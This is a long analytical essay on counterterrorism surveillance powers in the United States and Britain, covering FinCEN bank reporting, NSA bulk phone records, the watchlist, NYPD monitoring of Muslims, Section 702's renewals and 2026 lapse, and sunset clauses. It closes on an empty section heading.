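Banks, like counterterrorism officials, are blamed more for missing a threat than for suspecting an innocent person. In October 2024 FinCEN fined TD Bank $1.3 billion for failing to monitor its customers properly. A bank that reports an innocent customer pays nothing, because the law protects it from lawsuits over its reports. If a customer keeps setting off alerts, closing the account is often cheaper than investigating again, and the secrecy rules make it hard for the bank to explain why.

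Nobody counts how many people lose accounts this way, though surveys of particular groups suggest it is common. The GAO estimated that about 80 percent of banks near the Mexican border closed accounts between 2014 and 2016 for reasons related to money-laundering risk. A 2017 survey for the Charity & Security Network found that two-thirds of American charities working abroad had trouble with banks, mostly delayed transfers, and that about 6 percent had lost an account.

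Cannabis businesses are a special case because federal rules have required banks to report them even where state law allows the trade. In about 80 percent of these reports, the bank flags nothing suspicious beyond the customer's line of business, and in about 13 percent it states that it has ended the relationship, according to The Marijuana Herald's *FinCEN Releases Latest Cannabis Banking Data, Raising Questions Over Reporting Rules* (2025). Some of the customers dropped may have been breaking state law.

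### Changes in 2025 and 2026

The second Trump administration has loosened the rules for many businesses while directing the system at new targets. In March 2025 FinCEN stopped requiring American companies to report who owns them. In October it told banks they need not file a report merely because a customer's transactions come close to $10,000. In an August executive order, Trump told regulators to stop pressing banks to drop customers to protect the banks' reputations. FinCEN credits its deregulation with $10 billion in savings, according to the law firm Sidley's April 2026 summary, *Evolving AML/CFT Expectations and Enforcement Priorities*.

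In March 2025 FinCEN increased surveillance near the Mexican border by ordering money transfer and cheque-cashing businesses in 30 postal areas of California and Texas to report cash transactions above $200. Judges blocked the order for some of the businesses that sued, and FinCEN raised the threshold to $1,000 that September. In August 2026 FinCEN published an analysis of 67,540 reports connected with suspected human smuggling. Money transfer firms and similar businesses had filed about 97 percent of them. Many migrants use these firms to send wages home, so they are more exposed to this kind of monitoring than people who use only banks.

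### Conditions under which powers spread

Powers to obtain general-purpose data are the most easily extended to new purposes. Bank records show rent, donations, travel and medical bills, so almost any investigator can find something relevant in them. Searching passers-by for weapons, by contrast, produces little information that would be useful to a tax inspector.

The effort each extra use takes also matters. A section 314(a) request has to name suspects and go through FinCEN, and agencies made about a thousand in fiscal year 2025. They searched the stored reports 60,000 times as often. The comparison is rough, because a request can cover several people and a search may take seconds, but the ease of searching probably explains much of the difference. Ease of use could also explain the growth in delayed-notice warrants, if many of them are for tracking phones rather than entering homes. British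 councils, by contrast, had to pay someone to keep watch from a car, and after 2012 they also needed a magistrate's approval.

A third condition is the number of agencies with access. FinCEN's search system is open to 464 federal, state and local agencies, each with its own priorities. Most had no part in the 2001 debates, and an agency that investigates benefit fraud has no reason to consider whether Congress had terrorism in mind.

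Finally, vague definitions let officials extend a power without seeking approval. "A threat to public safety and order" can describe a bomber or a protester, and a transaction with "no apparent lawful purpose" may only be one that a bank employee doesn't understand. Definitions can also change after a power is granted. In 2025 the Trump administration designated several drug cartels as foreign terrorist organisations, and the FBI now lists a programme for organised crime groups with that status. Some drug investigations can therefore count as counterterrorism, so a rise in terrorism's share of future statistics would not necessarily mean that agencies had returned to what Congress intended in 2001.

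## What the powers cost and what they achieved

Agencies used delayed-notice warrants and bank reports mostly against ordinary crime. But a power can drift from its purpose and still be worth having, or keep to its purpose and achieve nothing. Courts in Europe and many other places decide such questions with the proportionality test, which grew out of German administrative law. Once a government has shown that its aim is legitimate, judges ask whether the measure is:

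- **Suitable**: it helps to achieve the aim.
- **Necessary**: nothing less intrusive would work about as well.
- **Not excessive**: the benefit outweighs the harm to people's rights.

Necessity also means counting only the benefits that less intrusive methods would not achieve. If a dragnet would catch ten plotters and ordinary warrants would catch nine of them, the dragnet's benefit is one more plotter caught, and that has to justify its harm.

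American courts don't generally apply the test in this form, but the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board (PCLOB), an independent agency that reviews American counterterrorism programmes, has come close. In 2014 it asked whether a surveillance programme got results that less intrusive methods could not, and whether that extra value outweighed the loss of privacy. Testifying to Congress as the board's chairman, Medine (2014, *Statement of David Medine*) put the burden of proof on the government, as the 9/11 Commission had recommended.

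People lose privacy when officials hold their records, even if nobody reads them. Some people give up lawful speech, reading or association because they think someone is watching, which is called a chilling effect. Officials also wrongly suspect some people, and the burden falls more heavily on some groups. Mueller and Stewart estimate the extra financial cost of American domestic security as a whole at $75 billion a year.

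### Everyone's phone records

The National Security Agency (NSA) began collecting Americans' phone records in bulk in late 2001 on the president's authority alone. In May 2006 the secret Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court approved the collection under Section 215 of the Patriot Act, which let the FBI obtain business records relevant to an investigation. The public learned of it in June 2013, when The Guardian published documents leaked by Edward Snowden, an NSA contractor.

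The court ordered certain phone companies to give the NSA nearly all their call records every day, and renewed the order about every 90 days. Each record showed which numbers were in contact, when and for how long, but not the callers' names or what anyone said. The NSA kept the records for five years. To search them, an analyst needed a "seed", a phone number that one of 22 designated officials reasonably suspected was linked to terrorism.

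A search returned the numbers in contact with the seed, the numbers in contact with those, and the numbers in contact with that second group. If every number had 75 contacts and none overlapped, one seed would lead to more than 420,000 numbers. The NSA used fewer than 300 seeds in 2012. Late that year it began running the searches automatically and storing the results in a separate database, which analysts could search without showing suspicion again.

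After the leak, intelligence agencies compiled a list of 54 counterterrorism "success stories" from their surveillance programmes. Twelve involved the phone records. The board had access to classified files on all twelve, and in PCLOB's *Report on the Telephone Records Program Conducted under Section 215* (2014) it sorted them by what the records had contributed. Some cases count more than once:

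| What the phone records did | Cases |
|---|---|
| Added or confirmed details about known suspects or plots | 7 |
| Showed that a foreign suspect or plot had no American contacts | 5 |
| Helped the FBI rank urgent leads | 4 |
| Identified an unknown suspect | 1 |
| Showed that a known suspect had entered the country | 0 |
| Uncovered a plot | 0 |
| Disrupted a plot | 0 |

The board could not find one case involving a threat to the United States in which the programme had made a concrete difference to the outcome. Officials had often cited the 2009 plot to bomb the New York subway, the same plot that fusion centres claimed to have helped uncover. The NSA actually found it by monitoring the email of an al-Qaeda courier in Pakistan, who received urgent questions about mixing explosives from a man near Denver, Najibullah Zazi. The phone records later supplied an unknown number for one of Zazi's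 accomplices, but the FBI already knew about the accomplice. (Targeted monitoring of foreigners has a better reputation, and Nextgov's *Single-member surveillance watchdog backs 702 powers, raising independence questions* (2026) credits Section 702 with helping to stop attacks.)

The one suspect the programme arguably identified was Basaaly Moalin, a San Diego man who sent money to the Somali group al-Shabaab but was not planning an attack. His number had already come up in other FBI investigations, and the NSA found the link by starting from a Somali number it was tracking. The board therefore doubted that finding him had required the whole country's records. In 2020 a federal appeals court upheld his conviction but said the classified evidence was inconsistent with any public impression that the records had been important to his case.

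### The case for keeping the records

The programme's defenders said it could have prevented the September 2001 attacks. In early 2000 Khalid al-Mihdhar, later one of the hijackers, phoned an al-Qaeda safe house in Yemen from San Diego. The NSA was listening to the calls but did not know where he was. The board replied that the NSA already had the safe house's number and could have asked phone companies for records of calls to that number alone. The CIA also knew that Mihdhar had an American visa and did not tell the FBI. The board makes a convincing case that the programme was not needed here, though requests to separate companies might have taken longer.

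The defenders also compared the programme to fire insurance, which is worth buying even if the house never burns down. The board replied that the programme had given no warning of three attempted attacks, including the subway plot and the failed car bombing in Times Square.

Two of the five board members, Rachel Brand and Elisebeth Collins Cook, opposed shutting the programme down. Brand argued that its main value was having the records ready for the next large plot, so a lack of past successes proved little. She thought the loss of privacy was small, because officials never looked at most of the records and the numbers had no names attached. Cook valued the "peace of mind" of being able to establish quickly that a foreign plot had no American side. She also questioned the majority's reasoning, because if other methods could already reveal nearly everything the programme revealed, the programme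 might take away little extra privacy.

A fairly good answer to her question is that other methods expose the calls of suspects and their contacts, while bulk collection also puts everybody else's calls in a government database. It is harder to say whether stored but unread records do much harm, and people who agree on all the facts disagree about this. Brand's insurance argument is difficult to refute, but it would justify almost any database, and in this case it meant collecting every American's calling history. Even Cook agreed that the government had not shown that the programme, as it then stood, justified its risks to privacy.

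A panel that President Obama appointed had reached a similar conclusion a month earlier, finding that the programme was "not essential to preventing attacks", according to the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank. But one of the panel's members, the former CIA deputy director Michael Morell, wrote soon afterwards that the programme would probably have prevented the September 2001 attacks. In May 2015 a federal appeals court ruled that Section 215 had never authorised bulk collection, as the board's majority had concluded. Congress passed the USA Freedom Act the next month, and the NSA stopped the bulk collection that November.

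### A smaller programme that cost $100 million

Under the new law, phone companies kept the records, and the NSA needed the court's approval to obtain those within two steps of a suspect's number. The NSA still received 151 million records in 2016, 534 million in 2017 and 434 million in 2018, according to the PCLOB, although these totals include duplicates. The 2018 records involved more than 19 million phone numbers. FCW, a magazine about government technology, reported that those records came from only 11 targets.

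The programme led to 15 intelligence reports in about three years, and only two of them told the FBI anything new. According to *Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board Releases Report* (Setzer, 2020), the FBI checked a person after one of these reports and decided to do nothing more. The other gave new information about a phone number that officials already knew about, and it led to a foreign intelligence investigation. The government has not said what came of that investigation.

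Two board members, Edward Felten and Travis LeBlanc, noted in a PCLOB statement that the programme had cost more than $100 million. That is about $50 million for each report with new information. In the PCLOB report, two colleagues, Aditya Bamzai and Jane Nitze, attributed part of the poor return to changes in technology. Many people had switched from ordinary phone calls to messaging apps, which left no record with the phone company.

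The NSA also kept receiving records it had no right to have. In 2018 it deleted everything it had collected under the law since 2015, and in early 2019 it suspended the programme. These decisions show that the agency cared about more than its powers. Even so, the Trump administration asked Congress to make the authority permanent in case it became useful again, but Congress let it lapse in March 2020.

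### Why a British reviewer reached the opposite conclusion

Britain also collected communications data in bulk, and its reviewer was much more impressed. In 2016 the government asked David Anderson, then the independent reviewer of terrorism laws, whether the intelligence agencies needed four bulk powers in a bill before Parliament. The powers would let the agencies intercept messages, acquire communications data, hack equipment and hold large sets of personal data. Anderson and three colleagues, all with security clearance, studied about 60 cases and some of the agencies' internal documents.

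Anderson's *Report of the Bulk Powers Review* (2016) found that the operational case was proven for all the powers except bulk hacking, for which it was distinct but not yet proven. Alternatives sometimes existed but were often slower, riskier or more intrusive.

Some of the difference from the American finding comes from how the agencies used the data. In 2015 MI5, Britain's domestic security service, made 20,042 applications to look at bulk communications data, covering more than 122,000 items, whereas the NSA had used fewer than 300 seeds in 2012. British agencies could also use the data to work on threats other than terrorism. Anderson accepted contributions to an investigation as evidence of value, while the American board put more weight on whether the records had changed the outcome, so some of the American "success stories" might have met his standard.

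Heavy use of a database shows that analysts find it convenient, which is weaker evidence than arrests or foiled plots. The agencies also supplied the case studies, and critics noted that two of Anderson's colleagues had held senior posts at Britain's signals intelligence agency, GCHQ, or the National Crime Agency. But his team, unlike his critics, could question officials and read the secret files. His findings are good evidence that the powers he called proven were suitable, and fairly good evidence that they were necessary. They are not evidence that the powers were proportionate overall, because the government had not asked him to judge that and he left it to Parliament.

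### Why an agency might want less privacy anyway

The political scientist Tiberiu Dragu argued in *Is There a Trade-off between Security and Liberty?* (2011) that an agency's request for a power is weaker evidence of the power's usefulness than its staff's expertise would suggest. In his mathematical model, a counterterrorism agency and a terrorist group each decide how much effort to make, taking into account what the other will do. Weaker privacy protections do not always make attacks less likely in the model, but the agency always prefers them.

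An example with invented numbers shows how this can happen. An agency can investigate plots basically or thoroughly, and being thorough takes 30 points' worth of its money and staff time. The agency loses 100 points if an attack succeeds.

| | Plots stopped by basic work | Plots stopped by thorough work | What the agency chooses | Plots that succeed | Agency's expected cost per plot |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
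| Strong privacy | 50% | 90% | Thorough | 10% | 40 points |
| Weak privacy | 70% | 95% | Basic | 30% | 30 points |

Under strong privacy rules, thorough work saves the agency 40 points in expected losses for 30 points of effort, so it is worth doing. When the rules weaken, basic work becomes good enough that thoroughness would save only 25 points, and the agency stops bothering. The agency is better off, but three times as many plots succeed. (The example leaves out the terrorists' reaction, which Dragu's model includes.)

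A government could spend the agency's savings on something else, so weaker privacy is not necessarily bad for the public overall. The result also depends on how much an attack hurts the agency. If it lost 200 points for each successful attack, it would choose thorough work under both sets of rules, and weaker privacy would cut the share of plots that succeed from 10 to 5 percent. Real officials strongly fear being blamed for an attack, so many agencies may be closer to this second case. Dragu's model shows that an agency could sincerely want more surveillance without the public becoming any safer, but it does not show that surveillance fails.

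### Chilled reading and searching

In June 2013 the Snowden leaks suddenly revealed surveillance that had been going on for years, which allowed researchers to compare behaviour before and after. In *Chilling Effects: Online Surveillance and Wikipedia Use* (2016), the law professor Jonathon Penney counted monthly views of 48 Wikipedia articles from January 2012 to August 2014. They covered terrorism-related subjects, such as car bombs and al-Qaeda, that the Department of Homeland Security listed among the terms it tracked on social media. He fitted one trend to the months before the leaks and another to the months after. Views fell at once by roughly 20 to 30 percent, depending on the calculation, and a rising trend turned into a falling one. The other groups of articles he used for comparison showed no similar change.

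The timing makes a chilling effect plausible, but with only one leak, anything else that changed around June 2013 could be responsible. The most obvious candidate is the Boston Marathon bombing that April, which probably sent many readers to articles about terrorism. Their interest would have faded by summer anyway. This fading interest could explain a sudden drop better than a decline lasting more than a year. Wikipedia's counts also cannot show who stopped reading or why.

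*Government Surveillance and Internet Search Behavior* (2014, later revised), by the privacy campaigner Alex Marthews and the economist Catherine Tucker, compared how Google searches for sensitive and harmless terms changed after the Snowden leaks. Marthews and Tucker asked people to rate 282 search terms by how likely each was to get them into trouble with the US government or embarrass them in front of a friend. In the first version, American searches for terms rated likely to cause trouble with the government fell by about 2 percent. In other countries, searches for personally sensitive terms fell too.

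This design is stronger than Penney's in one respect, because it compares many terms over the same weeks, and a general change in internet use would affect harmless terms as well. But Google publishes relative search volumes instead of counts, and some people may have switched to search engines that promise not to track them, losing a little convenience but reading as much as before. The effect is also about a tenth the size of Penney's, so the two studies together are much better evidence that a chilling effect exists than of its size.

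Both studies measure what happened when people learned about surveillance. The phone records programme chilled almost nobody while it was secret, but blaming the leak for the damage would reward governments for hiding what they do.

More recent work uses other kinds of evidence. For *The Chilling Effects of Surveillance and Human Rights*, Daragh Murray, Pete Fussey and colleagues (2024) interviewed people in Uganda and Zimbabwe, including journalists and activists, who described censoring themselves and avoiding contacts. Surveillance there can lead to arrest or violence, so the effects are probably stronger than in Britain or the United States. In *Big brother*, a laboratory experiment with 54 people, Kiley Seymour and colleagues (2024) found that those who knew cameras were watching them noticed faces almost a second sooner. That suggests they were more watchful, which is different from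 speaking less. In *Chilling Effects* (2025), Penney argues that surveillance makes people conform to what they think others expect, so looking only for silence misses much of the harm. None of this work shows how much lawful speech or reading a particular surveillance law suppresses.

### The terrorist watchlist

The US government's terrorist watchlist covers people it knows or reasonably suspects to be involved in terrorism, and some of their associates. It includes more than a million people, about 6,000 of them Americans, according to Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board figures in Just Security's *Oversight Board's Watchlist Report Underscores Need for Major Overhaul*. The Congressional Research Service's *The Terrorist Watchlist* cites press reports of about 2 million at the end of 2023. People on the No Fly List, the strictest part of the watchlist, cannot board a plane to,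 from or within the United States. Others may face extra searches at airports, lose a security clearance or have trouble becoming citizens.

About 40 percent of the travellers whom officials first flag as possible matches to the list turn out to be somebody else. Officials also list people by mistake. In 2004 an FBI agent misunderstood a form and put Rahinah Ibrahim, a Malaysian doctoral student at Stanford, on the No Fly List. Police handcuffed her at San Francisco airport a few weeks later. She sued in 2006 and learned why she had been listed only after about eight years of litigation.

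Travellers can complain to the Department of Homeland Security. GAO's *Terrorist Watchlist*, published in August 2025, covers roughly 20,000 complaints from American citizens and residents between December 2021 and September 2023, of which only 289 turned out to involve the watchlist. In 21 of those, officials had confused the traveller with someone else. The other 268 people were on the list, and the government removed 88 of them, about a third.

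A third is a high rate, but it doesn't mean that a third of all listings are mistakes. People with a weak case against them are more likely to complain, and officials may have removed some of them because their circumstances had changed. But most listed Americans have no way of knowing that they should complain, because the government normally refuses to tell people whether they are on the list. The Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee's *Mislabeled as a Threat* describes an exception for Americans on the No Fly List, made after a court found that the old process violated their right to due process. Even they wait a long time, and eight of the nine people who asked for the reasons during GAO's study period still had open cases at the end of it.

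Police also see the list when they check a driver's name. They receive instructions to approach listed people with caution, but officials in half of GAO's interviews with police agencies said their officers may not know how to respond to an alert, according to HSToday's *FBI Should Improve Guidance for State and Local Use of Terrorist Watchlist*. GAO recommended better communication and checks on training, and the FBI agreed.

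The burden falls mostly on Muslims. The Council on American-Islamic Relations, a Muslim civil rights group, examined a leaked copy of the list and found that almost all the names were Muslim. Most people on the list are foreigners, and after 2001 American agencies concentrated on jihadist groups, so the share of Muslim names does not prove that officials ignored evidence against others. But the rules let officials list someone partly, though not solely, because of religion or national origin.

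The list is also changing. *12,000 suspected terrorists anticipated at US border in 2026* (Giaritelli, 2026) reports that border officials are on course to encounter 12,292 known or suspected terrorists in 2026, about 16 times as many as before, because the government now classes several drug cartels as terrorist organisations. Reason's *Minority report* (2026) cites documents in which the FBI sought AI tools to flag Americans before they act, as the list's focus shifts toward domestic dissent.

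A list of dangerous people is plainly suitable in principle. Mihdhar returned to the United States in July 2001 partly because the CIA had not put him on one. That supports listing people like Mihdhar, but does little to justify adding a millionth name. Just Security points out that the oversight board avoided the question of whether the current list works, and the government has never publicly shown that it does.

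### Mapping Muslims in New York

After 2001 the New York police set up a small Demographics Unit to map where Muslims in the region lived, ate, shopped and prayed. Plainclothes officers visited cafes and bookshops, noted the owners' ethnic backgrounds and wrote down conversations they overheard. They worked from a list of 28 "ancestries of interest". The Associated Press exposed the unit in 2011.

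The department defended the unit by saying that if a foreign terrorist came to New York, the police would know where he might find a room or a job. But Thomas Galati, the head of the department's intelligence division, testified under oath in 2012 that the unit's work had not led to a single terrorism investigation since he started there in 2006. The police disbanded the unit in April 2014. They could have investigated actual suspects without it, so the programme looks unnecessary as well as ineffective.

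For *Mapping Muslims* (2013), lawyers and civil rights groups interviewed 57 Muslims in the region. Interviewees described avoiding political conversation, distrusting newcomers at the mosque and changing how they dressed. The interviewers were campaigning against the surveillance and did not choose a random sample, so we cannot tell from these accounts how common such reactions were. The accounts are still evidence of a kind of harm that would not appear in web traffic data. An informant in a student group can make its members suspicious of one another, and this may last after the informant leaves.

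Several Muslims sued in New Jersey, where the New York police had also conducted surveillance. A judge dismissed the case in February 2014, partly because any injury, in the judge's view, came from the Associated Press revealing the programme. An appeals court reinstated the case the next year and held that being singled out because of religion was itself an injury. The city settled in 2018 and paid about $75,000 in damages.

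### What nobody can measure

Surveillance can hinder terrorists without leading to an arrest. Osama bin Laden had no phone or internet connection at his last hiding place and sent messages by courier, in large part because he feared interception. This must have made it harder to run al-Qaeda, but no list of surveillance successes could show how many attacks it delayed. Some people presumably also consider violence but decide against it because they expect to be caught, and they have every reason not to tell anyone.

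Agencies also have successes they cannot describe without revealing their methods. Outsiders might assume that these secret cases are more impressive than the public ones, or that they are weaker because officials publicise their best. Reviewers with security clearance have found evidence for both views. In the United States, the board read the files on twelve successes claimed for the phone records and found only one, which was doubtful. In Britain, Anderson read the files and was convinced that the powers were useful.

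The costs are also hard to measure. There is no record when a student decides not to join a mosque group or a source decides not to call a journalist. Slow changes are the hardest to detect, because studies of chilling effects depend on comparing behaviour before and after people knew about surveillance. Someone who was 12 when Snowden's documents appeared is now about 25 and has never used the internet as an adult without knowing that the government might be watching, so researchers have no earlier adult behaviour to compare.

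## Sunset clauses, reviewers and courts as limits

Nobody can measure the costs or benefits of surveillance well, so it matters a lot who has to reconsider it and how often. Democracies rely mainly on sunset clauses, official reviewers and courts for this.

### Sunset clauses and the Patriot Act

A permanent law stays in force if legislators do nothing. In the United States, repealing one that the president wants to keep takes two-thirds of both chambers, because the president can veto the repeal. A power with a sunset clause ends on its expiry date unless Congress renews it, so a majority in either chamber can end it by refusing to renew. Lauenroth (2025), in *The Critical Nature of Sunset Provisions in National Security Legislation*, gives the example of the law that authorised the Iraq war. In 2021 the House voted 268 to 161 to repeal it, but the Senate never voted, so it stayed in force.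 If the law had been due to expire that year, the same House majority would have been enough to end it.

Berman (2013), in *The Paradox of Counterterrorism Sunset Provisions*, argued that sunset clauses in counterterrorism laws do the opposite of what their supporters hope. They seldom lead to a serious review, partly because supporters misjudge how the world will change before the expiry date, and partly because the president dominates counterterrorism policy. They also make sweeping laws easier to pass by reassuring hesitant legislators, so if no review follows, they help entrench the mistakes they were supposed to correct.

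The Patriot Act's first ten years fit her argument well. In 2006 Congress made all but three of the expiring provisions permanent. One of the three was Section 215, the basis for the bulk collection of phone records. Lawfare's *The Virtue of Sunsets?* describes how Congress, unable to agree on renewing the three in 2009, put a two-month extension into a defence spending bill, then added another year without changes. The phone records programme was running throughout, but it was secret, so the public debate could not take account of it.

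Lauenroth replies that Berman mistakes a correlation for a cause. He argues that Congress overreacts to attacks whether or not its laws have expiry dates, citing the authorisations of force from 2001 and 2002, which had none. But Berman could accept that overreach can happen without a sunset clause. A better objection is that the Bush White House fought the Patriot Act's sunset clauses, which would be odd if the clauses mainly helped the White House.

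Later events also weaken her argument. Section 215 was due to expire in June 2015, which forced Congress to decide what to do about the phone records. The three provisions lapsed in March 2020, though agents could keep using the old powers in investigations that had begun before the lapse.

### What Section 702 permits

Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act dates from 2008 and has had a sunset clause in every version. Ordinary surveillance under the act needs a court order for each target, and the government must show probable cause that the target is a foreign power or its agent. Section 702 dropped that requirement for foreigners abroad. Congressional Research Service's *The Impact of FISA Section 702’s Repeal* (2026) explains the procedure:

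1. The attorney general and the director of national intelligence write a certification, with rules for choosing targets, handling the data and searching it.
2. The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court reviews the rules and can approve them for up to a year. It does not approve individual targets.
3. The agencies choose targets, who must be foreigners they reasonably believe to be outside the United States.
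4. The government directs American phone and internet companies to hand over the targets' communications.
5. The agencies store the messages and search them later.

The agencies had 349,823 targets in 2025, according to *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026). They can target people they do not suspect of terrorism or any other crime, because foreign intelligence also covers subjects such as diplomacy and weapons programmes.

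The database includes Americans' messages to and from targets. An American who emails a cousin in Lahore or a customer in Shenzhen may be in it without knowing. Officials call this incidental collection, and the government has never published an estimate of how many Americans it affects.

The main dispute is about the last step, in which the FBI can search the stored messages for an American's name or email address without a warrant, although it would have needed one to collect that person's messages directly. CSIS's *Section 702* defends the practice by arguing that the government may read information it already lawfully holds, just as the FBI can obtain a suspect's tax return without a warrant. It adds that the surveillance court has ruled four times that such a search is not a separate event under the Fourth Amendment, which protects Americans against unreasonable searches. The comparison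 with tax returns is imperfect because taxpayers, unlike people emailing each other, send the information to the government themselves.

### Improper searches and claims of value

Between 2020 and early 2022, FBI staff ran more than 278,000 searches that broke the legal standards, according to *FBI Section 702 query violations*. They looked up Black Lives Matter protesters, participants in the Capitol attack, donors to a congressional campaign, journalists, members of Congress and crime victims. The surveillance court called the violations "persistent and widespread". Some happened because the FBI's computer system searched Section 702 data by default until the bureau changed the setting in 2021.

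The FBI's count of searches for Americans' information then fell from 119,383 in 2022 to 5,518 in 2024, before rising to 7,413 in 2025. Supporters of the law also cite a Justice Department calculation that 98.6 percent of searches complied with the rules (Senate Republican Leader, *Senate Democrats Must Not Let FISA Section 702 Lapse*, 2026). At that rate, about 100 of the searches in 2025 would have been improper. But Goitein (2026) told Congress in January that the FBI had failed to track all its searches, so the real number could be much higher.

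Officials say more than 60 percent of the President's Daily Brief, an intelligence summary, relies on information collected under Section 702. Heavy use alone is weak evidence of value, but Section 702 has also produced results. The NSA found the 2009 New York subway plot while using Section 702, and the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, which found little value in the phone records, judged Section 702 valuable in 2014 and 2023.

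The case for collecting foreigners' messages is therefore fairly strong, but it is weaker for searching those messages for information about Americans without a warrant. In 2023 a majority of the board wanted a court to approve such searches. The government replied that this would dangerously slow investigations. In April 2024 a proposal to require a warrant failed in the House on a 212 to 212 tie.

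### Sixteen years of renewals

Congress renewed Section 702 in 2012 without major changes. The next renewal, in January 2018, added rules on searching for Americans. A few months before that debate, the NSA had stopped collecting messages that merely mentioned a target, after the surveillance court found the agency was breaking the rules. In December 2023 Congress again ran out of time and put a four-month extension into the annual defence bill.

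The April 2024 renewal required a supervisor or lawyer to approve each FBI search for an American, banned political appointees from taking part in those approvals, and ended nearly all searches for evidence of ordinary crimes. But it also expanded the power, and Goitein says it let the government demand help from a "dizzying range" of companies and organisations, far beyond phone and internet providers.

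Lauenroth thinks the expiry dates made the privacy protections possible. Neither the 2018 nor the 2024 renewal got two-thirds of the House, so a president could probably have blocked the same protections with a veto if they had been in a separate bill. He also found that Lawfare, a website on national security law, published 27 articles with "Section 702" in the title in 2023, compared with five in 2018. The law was due to expire in 2023, and the government released an unusual number of secret documents to make its case.

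This is more than one would expect from Berman's argument. But the FBI made some of its changes before Congress required them, and the surveillance court was also pressing it, so the changes cannot all be attributed to the expiry dates. The wider definition of who must help also shows that an agency can use a renewal debate to ask for more power.

### The lapse of 2026

Section 702 was due to expire again in April 2026. According to Tuccille's *Congress Still Has a Chance To Curb Section 702 Surveillance Abuses* (2026), President Trump had switched from opposing the law to supporting it, and renewal seemed certain, but Congress agreed only to extend it to 30 April. On 29 April the House passed a longer renewal by 235 votes to 191, with 42 Democrats in favor, according to Common Dreams' *'Dangerous and Shameful'* (2026). The bill had little chance in the Senate, so the next day both chambers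 passed another extension, of 45 days, the House by 261 to 111.

In early June Trump chose Bill Pulte, a loyal housing finance official, to lead the Office of the Director of National Intelligence temporarily, and Democratic support for renewing Section 702 collapsed. Seven Republicans joined Democrats to block a renewal in the Senate, and on 11 June the House rejected an extension by 218 votes to 198. Section 702 expired at midnight on 12 June, for the first time since 2008, as EPIC's *FISA Section 702 Almost Certain to Expire After House Votes Against Extension* (2026) had predicted the day before.

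EFF said critics had Pulte to thank for the lapse. That is partly right, although the Brennan Center noted that the speaker of the House had twice failed to advance a renewal before the appointment. Many of the legislators who changed sides seem to have been more worried about who would use the power than about the power itself. A sunset clause can be useful in this way because it lets a legislature withdraw a power when it stops trusting the people in charge. But this differs from the calm review of costs and benefits that supporters usually describe.

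The surveillance did not stop. The surveillance court had approved a new one-year certification in March 2026, and under the 2008 law, such orders remain in force until they expire. The government can therefore keep collecting until 17 March 2027, nine months after the law's expiry. The Congressional Research Service explains that companies must still obey the government's directives and that the court can still compel them to do so. The court had decided a similar question in 2008, when an earlier surveillance law expired and the government wanted to enforce a directive issued under it.

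After that date it would generally need a separate court order, based on probable cause, for each target, which it could not plausibly get for 350,000 people. Six days before the lapse, two senior Republican senators urged Secretary of State Marco Rubio to have an executive order drafted, if necessary, to fill the gap. A president might thus try to replace part of an expired law without a vote.

Democrats won majorities in both chambers in the November 2026 midterms and will take control in January 2027. Supporters of Section 702 want to renew it before then. Baratta (2026), in *Intelligence Hawks Plot to Sneak Through Warrantless Spying*, reported a plan to attach it to the defence bill, which Congress passes every year. Jim Himes, the senior Democrat on the House intelligence committee, gave the reason openly, saying that "a very different 702" would emerge if Congress waited until 2027.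 Sledge (2026), in *Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump’s Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress*, wrote on 20 November that Mark Warner, Himes's counterpart in the Senate, also wanted to renew it in 2026, while Senator Ron Wyden was holding out for major reforms.

Demand Progress' *Privacy Advocates to Congress* (2026) announced a letter from 27 organisations against including Section 702 in the defence bill. The director of national intelligence, the attorney general and the head of the CIA wrote to Congress that delay would put lives at risk. The two chambers' negotiators had not settled the matter by 18 November, and it was still in dispute in early December.

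A law can therefore expire while the surveillance it authorised continues. This is reasonable in one respect, since the agencies could lose information in the middle of an investigation if collection stopped abruptly. But it also reduces the pressure on both sides to compromise, and most people who heard in June that the law had expired probably assumed that the collection had ended too. Congress could avoid this by also setting an end date for the surveillance, perhaps a month or two after the law expires.

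### Ackerman's escalator

After the September 2001 attacks, the law professor Bruce Ackerman proposed a rule to make emergency powers much harder to keep renewing. A president could declare an emergency alone for a week or two, and a simple majority of the legislature could then extend it for about two months. The next two months would need 60 percent, the two after that 70 percent, and every later extension 80 percent. At that stage, 88 of the 435 members of the House could end the emergency.

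Ackerman reasoned that terrorists could kill many people but could not take over the government of a stable democracy. In *This Is Not a War*, he described the greater long-term danger as the permanent and widespread destruction of basic rights by governments responding to repeated attacks. South Africa's constitution has a milder version of his rule, under which parliament can first extend a state of emergency by a simple majority but needs 60 percent for each later extension.

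Section 702 is not an emergency decree, and Ackerman did not design the escalator for laws that last several years. Still, applying his thresholds to it gives a sense of how demanding they are. This table leaves out two brief extensions, in December 2023 and mid-April 2026:

| House vote on Section 702 | For and against | Share in favour | Escalator threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2008 (original law) | 293–129 | 69% | Majority |
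| September 2012 | 301–118 | 72% | 60% |
| January 2018 | 256–164 | 61% | 70% |
| April 2024 | 273–147 | 65% | 80% |
| 29 April 2026 | 235–191 | 55% | 80% |
| 30 April 2026 (45 days) | 261–111 | 70% | 80% |

Under these thresholds, Section 702 would have ended in January 2018. Even if the count had restarted in 2026, the vote of 29 April would have failed the 60 percent test. The vote of 30 April would have passed the 70 percent test only if the share were measured among members voting, because the 261 votes for it were 60 percent of all House seats.

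Legislators would probably behave differently under such a rule, however. To get 70 percent in 2018, supporters might have accepted a warrant requirement. The escalator might therefore end fewer powers than the table suggests and give critics more influence over the rest. But a minority could also use this influence to demand something unrelated, or to end a power that was working well.

Adrian Vermeule objected that Ackerman's proposal defeats itself. Ackerman wants the escalator because he expects legislators to panic after an attack. But legislators prone to panic would not adopt a rule that constrains them, and they would repeal or evade one that an earlier legislature had adopted. The objection is strong against an escalator in an ordinary statute, which a simple majority can change. It is weaker against a constitutional rule adopted in calmer times, since South Africa did adopt one.

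But South Africa's experience also supports Vermeule. When Covid-19 arrived in March 2020, the government declared a "state of disaster" under an ordinary law instead of a state of emergency. A minister could extend the state of disaster month by month without a vote in parliament, and the government kept it going for just over two years. The disaster law did give the government less power to suspend rights than a state of emergency would have. A government fighting terrorism could similarly evade an escalator by copying its emergency powers into ordinary law, as France did in 2017.

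### Reviewers in Britain and the United States

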